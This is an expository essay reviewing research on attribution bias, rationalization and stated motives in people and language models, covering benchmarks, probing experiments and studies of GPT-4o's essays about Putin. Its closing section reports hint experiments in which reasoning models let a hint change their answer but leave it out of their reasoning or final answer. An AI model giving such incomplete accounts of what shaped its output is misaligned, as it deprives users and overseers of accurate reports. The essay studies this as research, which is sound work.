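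The score measures the actor-observer asymmetry because only the role changes. A model that always attributed behavior to character, answering 6 out of 7 as both actor and observer, would score zero and look unbiased. When the answers differ, the score does not show which is wrong. But the test can separate the effect of role from that of knowledge more easily than tests on people can. People usually know more about their own circumstances than an onlooker does, which gives them a good reason to explain their own acts differently. A prompt can give both roles the same facts, so any consistent difference must come from the role.

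GPT-4o scored much higher, 0.59, on a separate test of self-serving bias, the habit of taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. That ordering loosely resembles what Malle found in people, but it rests on one model's scores on two tests. The results are also dated, because Malberg and colleagues tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5, which developers have since replaced several times.

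### People who act under orders

Yu and colleagues' benchmark of responsibility and blame covers newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Some of its stories are adapted from Reddit, and Yu and colleagues wrote others from 11 templates, including traffic accidents, laboratory mishaps and military strikes. Some of the characters act under explicit orders. The model rates each character's responsibility and blame separately, as none, low, medium or high, because someone may be responsible for an accident and still have a good excuse.

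Grok 4.3 agreed with the experts most often, on 58 percent of questions. The average across all 32 models was 43 percent for responsibility and 40 percent for blame. Always giving the most common answer would have matched about 41 percent of the responsibility labels, so the average model was only slightly better than that at choosing the exact level. But very small models lower the average, and a model can get the level wrong and still rank the characters correctly.

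Chains of command proved difficult even for the better models. GPT-5-mini agreed with the experts about responsibility in 56 percent of cases when neither character had special authority over the other, but in only 46 percent when one commanded the other. Yu and colleagues also compared how the models and the experts ranked the characters within each story, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Grok's ranking of responsibility scored 0.67 for characters without special authority and 0.32 for chains of command. Its ranking of blame fell less, from 0.76 to about 0.65. The models apparently have more trouble dividing responsibility between those who give orders and those who carry them out than judging who deserves more blame.

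One of the benchmark's five considerations is voluntariness, which is absent when coercion, authority or pressure constrains a character's choice. GPT-5-mini matched the experts' responsibility labels 70 percent of the time when the character acted freely and 59 percent when he did not. Grok's figures were 67 and 57 percent. On blame labels, the gap between the two conditions was close to zero for GPT-5-mini and about three points for Grok.

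A model that overrates character should be too harsh on people under pressure, but these percentages do not show the direction of the errors. GPT-5-mini may have held the soldiers too responsible or excused them too readily. Researchers could find out by running a model on the published dataset and counting how often its label is higher or lower than the experts', separately for free and constrained characters. Yu and colleagues caution that the groups also contain different mixes of stories, so the count would need to compare similar stories.

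The stories make such a comparison hard. In each template, a character's role determines whether they act voluntarily. A subordinate in a chain of command acts under orders, while a driver in a traffic accident does not. The stories vary in whether characters knew about the danger or could have prevented the harm. The dataset therefore has no matched stories in which the same soldier fires on the same building, once under orders and once by choice. Jones and Harris's essay experiments depended on this kind of contrast.

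Yu and colleagues told the experts to consider whether the person had acted voluntarily and whether there were excuses, and described the "medium" level as suitable for someone whose role limited what he could do. Two psychologists with a written reminder to allow for circumstances probably do so more carefully than most people. A model might therefore disagree with them because it had absorbed the ordinary habit of judging constrained people harshly.

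Judging whether someone deserves blame is also different from judging their character. A soldier can deserve blame for one cowardly decision without being a coward, and a callous soldier may deserve none if he did nothing wrong that day. Finding that models blame obedient soldiers too much would make it more plausible that they are biased about the soldiers' character, but would not prove it, because the models might be holding soldiers to a strict standard of conduct.

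### Do models register the pressure at all?

A model might overrate character because it never registers the circumstances. Yu and colleagues' experiments on the internals of five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, suggest that this is probably not the whole explanation. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. They trained simple classifiers to tell from these numbers whether, for example, a character had acted freely. For the constructed stories, they trained each classifier on seven types of event and tested it on an eighth, so it could not succeed by memorizing a setting.

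The classifiers approached 90 percent accuracy for intention and for duty in three of the five models, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy for voluntariness varied more from model to model. Much of the information was available before the model had written any reasoning. Averaged over models, layers and considerations, classifiers using the hidden state at the end of the prompt were right 73.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than those using the hidden state just before the verdict.

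Detecting information does not prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also altered the hidden states. They took the direction that the classifier associated with voluntariness, removed what it shared with the directions for the other considerations, and pushed the state along what remained just before the verdict. If the model judges as attribution theory describes, a push toward "acted freely" should make the verdict harsher, and a push the other way should make it milder. The test required more than half of the verdicts to shift as predicted when compared with the unaltered model, with a random push of equal size, and with a push derived from scrambled labels.

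Voluntariness passed in all five models, but only in certain middle layers. Intention and duty passed more consistently. Across all five considerations, 33 of 50 combinations passed 60 percent of the way through the models, compared with six near the beginning and nine at the last layer.

These models therefore contain something that tracks pressure on a character, and it can change their verdicts in the right direction. But it may not change them enough. An observer who lowers his verdict from high to medium when the facts warrant low still underrates the circumstances. The classifier may also partly be detecting subordinates rather than pressure, since the constructed stories tie voluntariness to role. This objection applies less to the Reddit stories, because people labeled each character's freedom individually.

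If models already register the relevant facts, reminding them to consider those facts may achieve little. When Yu and colleagues told the models to analyze all five considerations before answering, average agreement with the experts rose from 40.5 to 41.9 percent. Asking the models only to reason step by step raised it to 43.1 percent. In the study of disaster messages, telling Mistral to remove bias from its answer and try again lowered its score for one of the wildfires from 77.6 to 74.0. A general warning does not specify which part of an answer was biased, or in which direction.

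### A test that could find the bias

A sound test needs new stories, several levels of pressure, and questions about what the model expects people to do. Suppose a bus company may end its night service, and an employee publishes a letter supporting the plan. In some versions she chose to write it, in others her manager asked her to, and in others he threatened to fire her. The letter is sometimes forceful and sometimes half-hearted.

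The researchers ask the model how many employees favor the plan, how many supporters and opponents would write such a letter in those circumstances, and how likely it is that this writer favors the plan. The answers to the earlier questions imply an answer to the last one, by the same rule that applied to the Castro essays. The table shows what they would imply if the model said that 40 percent of employees favor the plan. (All the figures are invented.)

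| Circumstances | Supporters who would write this letter | Opponents who would write it | Implied probability that the writer is a supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 70% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Manager asks, letter of any quality | 90% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Manager asks, forceful letter | 45% | 12% | 0.71 |
| Manager asks, half-hearted letter | 45% | 48% | 0.38 |
| Manager threatens dismissal | 98% | 95% | 0.41 |

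How much the model should infer depends heavily on the quality of the letter. A reported probability of 0.70 agrees with the model's own estimates if it has read a forceful letter that the manager asked for, but is much higher than those estimates support if it knows only that the employee wrote some letter at the manager's request. Researchers who used a single letter and did not ask how hard opponents would try could mistake a reasonable inference for a bias, or miss a real bias.

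The size of an error is easiest to express in log-odds, the scale Walker and colleagues used for the museum visitor. A reported probability of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85, and the 0.50 that the model's own answers imply has log-odds of 0. The difference, 0.85, measures how far the conclusion exceeds what the model's beliefs support.

Those beliefs may also be false. Suppose that the researchers run the situation with real employees and find that 85 percent of opponents write the letter when a manager asks, not 60 percent. With the other figures unchanged, the correct probability is 0.41, and its log-odds are −0.35. The model's total error then divides into two parts:

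0.85 − (−0.35) = (0.85 − 0) + (0 − (−0.35)) = 0.85 + 0.35

Most of the error is faulty inference. The rest comes from underestimating how many people give in to a manager, and accurate figures on compliance would correct only that part.

The model should answer each question in a separate conversation. If it gives all the estimates in one conversation before its conclusion, a capable model may do the arithmetic. That would show that it can apply the rule to numbers it has just given, but not how it judges people when nobody has asked for numbers. Researchers should also repeat each question in different words, because a difference between two single answers may be noise. Models sometimes favor an option because of its position, so Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in half of their tests, and the study of disaster messages averaged over every possible order.

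Asking for a probability puts pressure on the model to treat the letter as relevant, as it did for Jones and Harris's participants. Researchers can measure this pressure with a version of the story in which the company's computer picks an employee at random and prints her name under a letter that the marketing department wrote. She had no part in the letter and her views didn't affect the selection, so the estimate should stay at 0.40. If it rises to 0.50, the model is responding to the presence of a letter alone, and researchers should expect some of the same effect in the other versions.

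The test should also include an open question, such as why the employee wrote the letter. A model might answer that her manager told her to and still raise its estimate that she agreed with him. Fixed options would hide this mismatch and rule out some ordinary explanations. Raj and colleagues give the example of a woman who received no award in a math competition because she had never entered it, an explanation that doesn't fit under effort, ability, difficulty or luck.

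People should answer the same questions about the same stories. Without their answers, researchers could show that a model contradicts its own estimates, but not whether it does so more or less than the people whose writing it learned from.

### Experiments that a model may recognize

The Castro essay and the quiz game appear in many textbooks and lecture notes, so a model that has learned from such texts may recognize them. Giving it either experiment and comparing its answers with the published ones would be easier, but would not show how it judges an employee or a soldier whom no textbook describes. The model could look biased because it is reproducing human ratings it has read about, or unbiased because it is repeating the textbook lesson that an assigned essay reveals nothing about its author.

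The second answer is especially misleading because a researcher who treated full discounting as the correct answer would give the model credit for reciting a rule that fails whenever some people's convictions lead them to refuse.

Changing the names and setting in a test only partly prevents a model from recognizing it. Malberg and colleagues filled each test with new details but deliberately kept the structure of the classic experiments, which a model may also have learned. Yu and colleagues varied the wording of their stories, but some of the scenarios come from well-known research on blame.

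Their Reddit stories carry a similar risk, since a model may have seen the original posts together with other users' verdicts. The researchers rewrote the posts and replaced the names, but all nine models they accessed through developers' own services still agreed with the experts about responsibility more often on these stories than on the constructed ones. Memorization could explain this, but the Reddit labels may also be easier to predict. Always giving the most common answer would match about 51 percent of the responsibility labels for these stories, and a much smaller language model trained directly on the benchmark reached 60 percent, close to GPT-5-mini's 62.

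A better safeguard is a story in which the familiar lesson gives the wrong answer. Suppose the prompt states that the bus company's manager asked 100 employees to write in favor of the plan, that 40 of them supported it, and that 40 of the 60 opponents refused while everyone else complied. Supporters wrote 40 of the 60 letters, so the probability that a given writer supports the plan is 0.67. A model that reasons from the facts in the prompt should answer close to 0.67, while one that has only learned that assigned letters are no evidence of the writer's views would stay at 0.40.

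## How does writing distort the record of people's motives?

Even a model that reasons correctly from the facts in a prompt relies on assumptions about why people usually act as they do, and it learns these mostly from text. In much of this text, people are explaining their own actions. Their explanations are a poor sample of motives even when the writers are honest, because people often don't know why they acted. Writers who do know may prefer to give a reason that makes them look good, and most actions are never written about.

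### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

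In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorizing "ocean-moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide." Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

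Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain a choice by asking what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. Most of their answers come from their culture. If so, a stranger should be able to explain the choice equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with an application for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers judged her and then said how each fact had affected their judgments. Other people, who saw only a summary of the facts, guessed what the effects would be.

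The readers' reports about the applicant's intelligence correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, and the strangers' guesses correlated 0.98. The readers' correlations were much lower for how much they liked her (−0.31), how sympathetic she seemed (0.14) and how flexible she seemed (0.11), and the strangers did about equally badly. The two groups' answers correlated 0.77 to 0.99 with each other across the four judgments, so the readers were accurate only where common opinion was accurate.

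Group results like these cannot show that any particular shopper was mistaken about herself. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could identify such mistakes in individuals. In it, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time, or at most 26 percent including every swap they later claimed to have spotted. Otherwise they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.

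Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps and kept quiet out of politeness. In those interviews, the researchers described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces to the participants who had reported nothing odd, and 84 percent said they would have noticed. The effect also extends to tastes and smells. Hall (2010) used a similar trick with these, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps.

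Raters who did not know which faces had been swapped judged explanations of swapped choices to be as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5 percent of those explanations. A model trained on the transcripts would have few cues for telling invented reasons from genuine ones.

Johansson and colleagues' experiment shows that people can invent a reason as fluently as they report one. It does not show how often they do so when nobody has tricked them, so it does not establish the radical reading the researchers mention, on which people normally invent their reasons and truthful reports are the exception. Some participants whose choice had been swapped described the original face, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn, so they still had some memory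 of what had attracted them.

### What survives the criticism of Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that this hardly helped them, because most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect. They found the position effect by accident, after failing to sway shoppers with the smell of the garments. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

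Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-application data found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own thinking. This is plausible because each reader saw only one version of the file, so the researchers could compare only average reports with average effects. If the applicant's looks raised one reader's opinion of her and lowered another's, and both readers said so correctly, the averages would hide their accuracy. Each correlation also rests on only five facts, too few to distinguish 0.14 from a much higher value.

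*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking study, argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may really have judged the right-hand pair to be the sheerest and chosen it for that reason. She would then be describing her decision correctly, even though she didn't know what produced her judgment. This is a fair defense of introspection, but a written record of the shoppers' explanations would still mislead anyone who used it to find out why the right-hand pair was so popular.

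Research on the question advanced slowly. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but note that no research program was continuing its work. The best evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism came from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or movies to watch, with nine attributes for each option, such as size or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they estimated from the choices.

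Reported and estimated weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an outside observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so people know something about their choices that a well-informed observer cannot work out.

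The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to watch how they chose, and later asked about attributes that the participants had spent 100 trials comparing. They did not ask whether participants favored the home on the right. People seem to report well on considerations they know they are weighing, but badly on influences they would never suspect. Someone reading a stated reason usually can't tell which of these unsuspected influences it omits.

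### Choosing a reason for an audience

A person who knows why she acted still has to decide what to tell people. In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that people use one another's words to predict what others will do and to coordinate with them. He rejected the idea that language mainly expresses something already present inside the speaker. Mills regarded motives as justifications that people offer for themselves and attribute to others, using different vocabularies in different situations and periods. An employee who resigns may give each audience a reason it will accept, telling her manager that she wants a new challenge and her friends that she can't stand the manager.

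In its strongest form, this view implies that text can't misrepresent a hidden motive, because there are no motives beyond the vocabulary people use to state them. Someone can reject that conclusion and still accept that the setting affects which reasons people state. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* objects that Mills tied these vocabularies too closely to social position and neglected their connection to a person's character. An employee who resigns may talk about new challenges partly because she likes to think of herself as ambitious. Her stated reason would then reveal something about her, even if it doesn't explain why she resigned.

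People most often demand a reason when someone has done something unexpected or wrong. Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, divide the answers into excuses and justifications. In an excuse, such as a soldier's "I was under orders", the speaker admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. In a justification, such as "the strike saved lives", he accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad. According to the notes site Shugyokai, the excuses Scott and Lyman distinguish include appeals to accident or biological drives, and scapegoating. The justifications include denying that anyone suffered harm, condemning the accusers, and appealing to loyalty.

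Writers who make excuses exaggerate the force of circumstances, while those who justify themselves exaggerate how far they acted for a good end. A model trained on both might learn to attribute bad actions to circumstances and good ones to values. That would be closer to the self-serving pattern that Malle found than to the correspondence bias. But an excuse can be true. A soldier who says he was following orders may really have had no choice, and a reader who dismissed every such claim as an excuse would misjudge him.

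The record also depends on the kind of text. *Public accounts* examined letters to newspapers that defended the use of Native American symbols by sports teams. The writers mostly offered justifications, such as that the practice was harmless or beneficial. They seldom made excuses, as one would expect from people who wanted the practice to continue, because an excuse admits that it is wrong. A model trained on thousands of such letters could learn a lot about how people defend the symbols but very little about why they became attached to them.

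Comparing what people report about their motives with what they do gives some idea of how much the two differ. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that a person is less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. In one experiment, participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. The researchers asked participants in every experiment, "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly," whether the other people had influenced them, and participants always said no. They may not have known, or they may have been ashamed to admit that something so trivial had kept them from helping, and a transcript of their answers would not show which.

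Embarrassment is less likely to explain the results of a 1969 experiment by Zimbardo and colleagues, which Nisbett and Wilson also review. Participants received painful electric shocks during a learning task. The researchers then asked them to repeat it, telling some that the research was very important and others only that the experimenter was curious. Those given the weaker reason learned faster the second time and showed smaller skin responses, apparently because they had justified continuing by deciding that the pain was not so bad. Yet they did not report significantly less pain than the others. To isolate the effect of self-presentation, researchers would have to keep the act the same and change only who hears the explanation.

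### Acts and reasons that never reach print

Nisbett and Wilson noticed that many experiments of this type measured both what participants did and what they said about their feelings, but very few of the published papers gave the correlation between the two. In two that did, it was zero. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the other researchers and asked for the figure. Only three replied that they still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero. A clear positive correlation would have supported the researchers' theories, so Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the unreported correlations were no higher. Anyone who had read only the published papers would have overestimated how well people's reports match their behavior.

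Outside science, too, whether an explanation gets written down depends on its content. Poulson (2017) quotes Scott and Lyman's remark that people give accounts "whenever an action is subject to a valuative inquiry," which means roughly whenever someone questions it. People rarely ask a commuter why she took her usual train, and they write essays about quitting their jobs far more often than about staying to pay the mortgage. The written record therefore contains many reasons for surprising or admirable acts but few for habits, which make up much of what people do.

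An example shows how this selection combines with self-presentation. Suppose 1,000 people give to a charity, 500 because they care about its cause and 500 because a colleague asked them in front of others. Of those who care about the cause, 50 write about the gift. Only ten of those who felt pressured do so, and eight of these ten claim to have given for the cause.

| | For the cause | Because a colleague asked | Share for the cause |
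|---|---|---|---|
| Motives of all donors | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Motives of donors who write | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Reasons they state | 58 | 2 | 97% |

Most of the distortion comes from who writes, not from dishonesty. Exposing all eight false claims would lower the share of accounts that name the cause only from 97 to 83 percent. If there were ten times as many donors with the same writing habits, the share would still be 97 percent.

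Editing can further distort the record of people's motives. A donor may have given because she cared about the cause, liked the colleague who asked, and had just received her salary. If she has one paragraph in a newsletter, the salary will be the first detail cut. The charity's staff then choose which donors to feature, and other publications repeat the best stories. A mixture of motives can become a single one without anyone lying. To measure the effect, researchers would need to question donors who never wrote anything, because the published accounts cannot show how many others are missing.

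### What a false reason can still reveal

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) agrees that a rationalization misdescribes the cause of an act but argues that inventing one can be useful. Habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do without calculation of costs and benefits, but they can still contain information, because experience, evolution or other people's experience shaped them. When someone explains a habitual act as if she had reasoned her way to it, she turns some of that information into beliefs and desires that she can use in later reasoning.

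Suppose a woman always crosses the street before a certain yard, a habit she formed as a child after a dog there chased her. When asked why, she says the dog is dangerous. She had no such thought when she crossed, so this is a rationalization. But the dog may well be dangerous, and now that she has put the belief into words, she can use it to plan a safe route to school for her son. She has inferred a belief from her own behavior, roughly as inverse reinforcement learning lets an outside observer infer goals and beliefs from someone else's.

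If Cushman is right, a stated reason that did not cause the act is still useful evidence, because it may express a true belief or a desire that the person will act on later. Mills's point about language leads to a similar conclusion. A donor who gave because a colleague was standing there, but announced that she gave for the children, will find it awkward to refuse the next appeal, so her statement may predict her future gifts better than it explains the past one.

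Even if Cushman's argument is right, rationalizations are not an accurate record of motives, and he himself calls them fictions. His argument also applies only when the behavior carries useful information. A shopper who chooses stockings because of their position, then concludes that she prefers a finer weave, has learned nothing about the stockings, because their position is unrelated to their quality. And if people invent reasons mainly to protect their reputations, as some of his critics believe, those reasons will often be wrong for planning. *Heroes of our own story*, a commentary on his article, points out that a full account must explain why people rationalize their own acts differently from other people's. Extracting information from behavior should work the same way whoever did the act, but protecting a reputation gives people a reason to favor themselves.

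### Texts that expose false reasons

People also write about unflattering motives, both their own and other people's. Colleagues gossip that a donor gave because the boss was watching. A novelist can show a character's vanity alongside his denial of it. Diarists admit to envy, lawyers confront witnesses with their own letters, and psychologists publish experiments like those with the stockings and the swapped faces. A language model learns from all of these, so it can learn that people rationalize and when they tend to do it.

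Training on next-word prediction may teach a model that people give different reasons to different readers. For example, a person might explain her resignation one way in a letter to her manager and another way in a message to a friend. A model that tracks who is writing to whom will predict both texts better than one that assumes a single reason. So a model trained mostly on presentable reasons need not treat them as people's real motives.

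These texts correct some distortions better than others. A gossiping colleague has no need to protect the donor's reputation, so he can expose a flattering lie. He is less useful when the donor herself doesn't know why she gave, because he probably shares her assumptions about what motivates people. When Latané and Darley described their experiments to outsiders, the outsiders also said that other people's presence would make no difference. The observers in Morris and colleagues' experiments saw every choice and had money at stake, yet they explained the choices less accurately than the choosers did. A gossip has usually seen less than those observers and may have a grudge.

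Diarists write mostly for themselves, but they may still not know their own motives. Novelists can't be wrong about a character's motive because they invented it, but a novel only shows what writers and readers find believable. Courts do test claims against evidence, although prosecutors usually don't have to prove a motive. Hate crimes are an exception. Experiments offer the strongest correction because researchers can vary a possible influence and observe what changes, without relying on anyone's explanation. But experiments cover few situations, and most report averages that don't reveal why a particular person acted.

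A model could learn about rationalization from these texts without applying it to a particular case. Suppose a model has learned that many donors who name a cause gave mainly because someone asked them. If a user asks whether donors rationalize, it can explain the psychology well. But when another user pastes in a donor's speech and asks why she gave, the model might just repeat her stated reason and answer that she cares deeply about the cause. It would do better to treat the cause as one possible motive and consider who asked her for the money and who was present when she gave. It should not simply replace her reason with a selfish one, because some donors who say they gave for the cause are telling the truth.

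## Do language models give presentable reasons instead of likely motives?

When a machine infers people's values from what they do, the result depends directly on whether it accepts a stated reason, such as a donor's, or also considers other motives. Much of the recent research instead examines how models explain their own outputs. This research is at most indirect evidence of how models judge donors, because a model could misreport why it picked an answer and still judge donors accurately. But it may show whether models have learned to rationalize.

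### Testing explanations against a known cause

To test whether a model prefers presentable reasons, researchers need cases where they know why people acted without relying on anyone's explanation. Experiments can provide such cases. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the swapped-faces trick to the rating of chatbot answers. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

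A researcher could show a model both answers, the participant's original choice, and the participant's explanation, without mentioning the swap. The researcher would then ask the model why the participant made that choice. The details in the explanation appear only in the rejected answer, so they can't be the reason. A model that repeats them gives more weight to a stated reason than to the evidence in its prompt. This test would miss most misleading reasons, though, because it catches only impossible ones.

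A donation experiment could test those explanations. In an invented example, researchers randomly divide 2,000 employees into two equal groups. A colleague asks each member of the first group for money in front of others, and 500 give. The colleague asks each member of the second group by private email, and 300 give. Because the groups are random, about 300 people in the first group would also have given if asked by email. So at least about 200 of the 500 public donors, or 40 percent, would not have.

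The researchers then ask a model how many of the 500 would have given in private. Any answer above 300 is too flattering to the donors. If the audience discouraged nobody from giving, 300 is correct and a much lower answer is too cynical. Asking with and without the results in the prompt would help show whether errors come from faulty inference or a distorted record. The researchers could also add a donor's speech to the prompt, which should hardly change the model's estimate if public and private donors give much the same speeches. The experiment should be new, so that the model cannot recall a published result.

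### Stated views and simulated decisions

Models can give a more acceptable answer to a direct question than their other behavior suggests. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) compared what six models said about social groups with what they did when they played members of those groups. Each model invented 100 characters for every gender, ethnic group and political leaning in each of four situations, then made a decision as each character. In one situation, the character receives a flood warning and must decide whether to evacuate. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which groups made a given choice. If 80 percent of women and 60 percent of men evacuated, with nonbinary characters in between, the difference would be 20 percentage points.

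To get the model's stated view, the researchers told it that somebody had evacuated and asked for that person's most likely gender, with "unknown" as one of the options. More advanced models showed less bias than older ones on such direct questions, but more bias in their characters' decisions. These decisions differed significantly between groups in nearly all the simulations. The differences were generally in the same direction as in studies of real people, but much larger.

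Answering "unknown" is not necessarily evasive. If the evacuation rates are 80 percent for women and 60 percent for men, and the two groups are the same size, women make up 57 percent of the evacuees in those groups. Someone who believed those rates could reasonably decline to guess. The instructions for inventing a character also included a question about how likely that person was to evacuate, which invites stereotypes. Still, the study gives some reason to check a model's direct answers against its predictions of behavior.

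Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports a similar change. Mahzarin Banaji, a Harvard psychologist, asked an early version of ChatGPT about its implicit biases, and it answered, "I am a white male." A month later, ChatGPT answered the same question with several paragraphs deploring bias. Banaji wonders whether the model had only learned not to reveal the earlier answer, but two replies are too few to tell.

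Researchers could use Li and colleagues' comparison to study motives. They would first ask a model to predict how many employees give in public and in private, then ask it in separate conversations why various public donors gave. If the predictions imply that 40 percent of the public donors would not have given in private, but the explanations almost never mention an audience, the model's reasons are more presentable than its predictions support.

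### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) borrowed an experiment from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move toward the position they defended, especially if they think they chose to write it. This resembles rationalization, because the new opinion makes what they did seem sensible.

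In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favor of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. After each essay, it rated Putin on four seven-point scales, including one for his overall leadership. The researchers called the ratings an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to rely on its broad knowledge, not on the essay. Its ratings still shifted toward the essay's position.

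A second study used 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they had plenty of one kind and needed the other. The table shows GPT-4o's average rating of Putin in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favorable.

| Essay | Under orders | With apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
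| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| On an unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

When the model wrote under orders, the gap was about three-quarters as large as when it appeared to have a choice. Compared with the unrelated essay, apparent choice added 0.29 to the shift in Putin's favor and 0.27 to the shift against him.

To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it had a choice, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate 600 essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Controlling for these ratings barely reduced the effect of choice. Harvard's article also reports that the result held for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

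The researchers describe the effects as far larger than those in people. That comparison is shaky because they measure the shift relative to how much the ratings vary within each condition. Repeated answers from one model probably vary less than the opinions of different people, which makes the same shift look bigger. On the original seven-point scale, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one.

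Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that all the text in a conversation influences what a model writes next. They repeated the first study in three versions and had the user supply the essay in some conversations. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position whether the model or the user had written it. The influence of earlier text is a good explanation, without dissonance, for the shift when the model was told to write the essay. But they did not repeat the second study, so they did not test the effect of choice. They point out that small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's output, which could explain that effect.

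Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and offer new data against the objection. Authorship also seems to matter in some tasks. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to its earlier answer, but not when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

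The effect of choice could also arise without a drive for consistency. Readers of the Castro essays inferred a stronger attitude when the writer had chosen his side. GPT-4o may have learned to make the same inference, applied it to the writer in its own conversation, and then continued to express the opinions it had inferred. To test this, researchers could tell GPT-4o that someone else wrote the essay, either freely or under orders, and ask it to rate Putin. If choice has the same effect there, the model does not need a sense of self to produce it.

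Lehr and colleagues also never asked GPT-4o why it wrote the essays, so they measured a change in its stated attitude but collected no stated reasons. Lehr said in an interview for *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) that other models may behave differently and that the mechanism is unknown.

### Influences that explanations leave out

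Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, allow a more direct test of stated reasons. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used this method on 12 models with openly available weights, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of its changed answers and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9 percent. In the 2025 study that Young followed, the figures were 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

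The exact percentages depend on how explanations are judged to acknowledge a hint. In other work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classification methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Rates vary much more than that across models, so models probably do differ in how often they acknowledge hints.

The answer shown to the user usually leaves out more than the thinking does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 percent of cases, the thinking mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5 percent. The shoppers who chose stockings by position apparently didn't know what had influenced them, whereas in these cases the model's thinking at least contained the relevant information. However, a keyword shows only that the model mentioned the hint,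 not that its thinking identified the hint as the cause.

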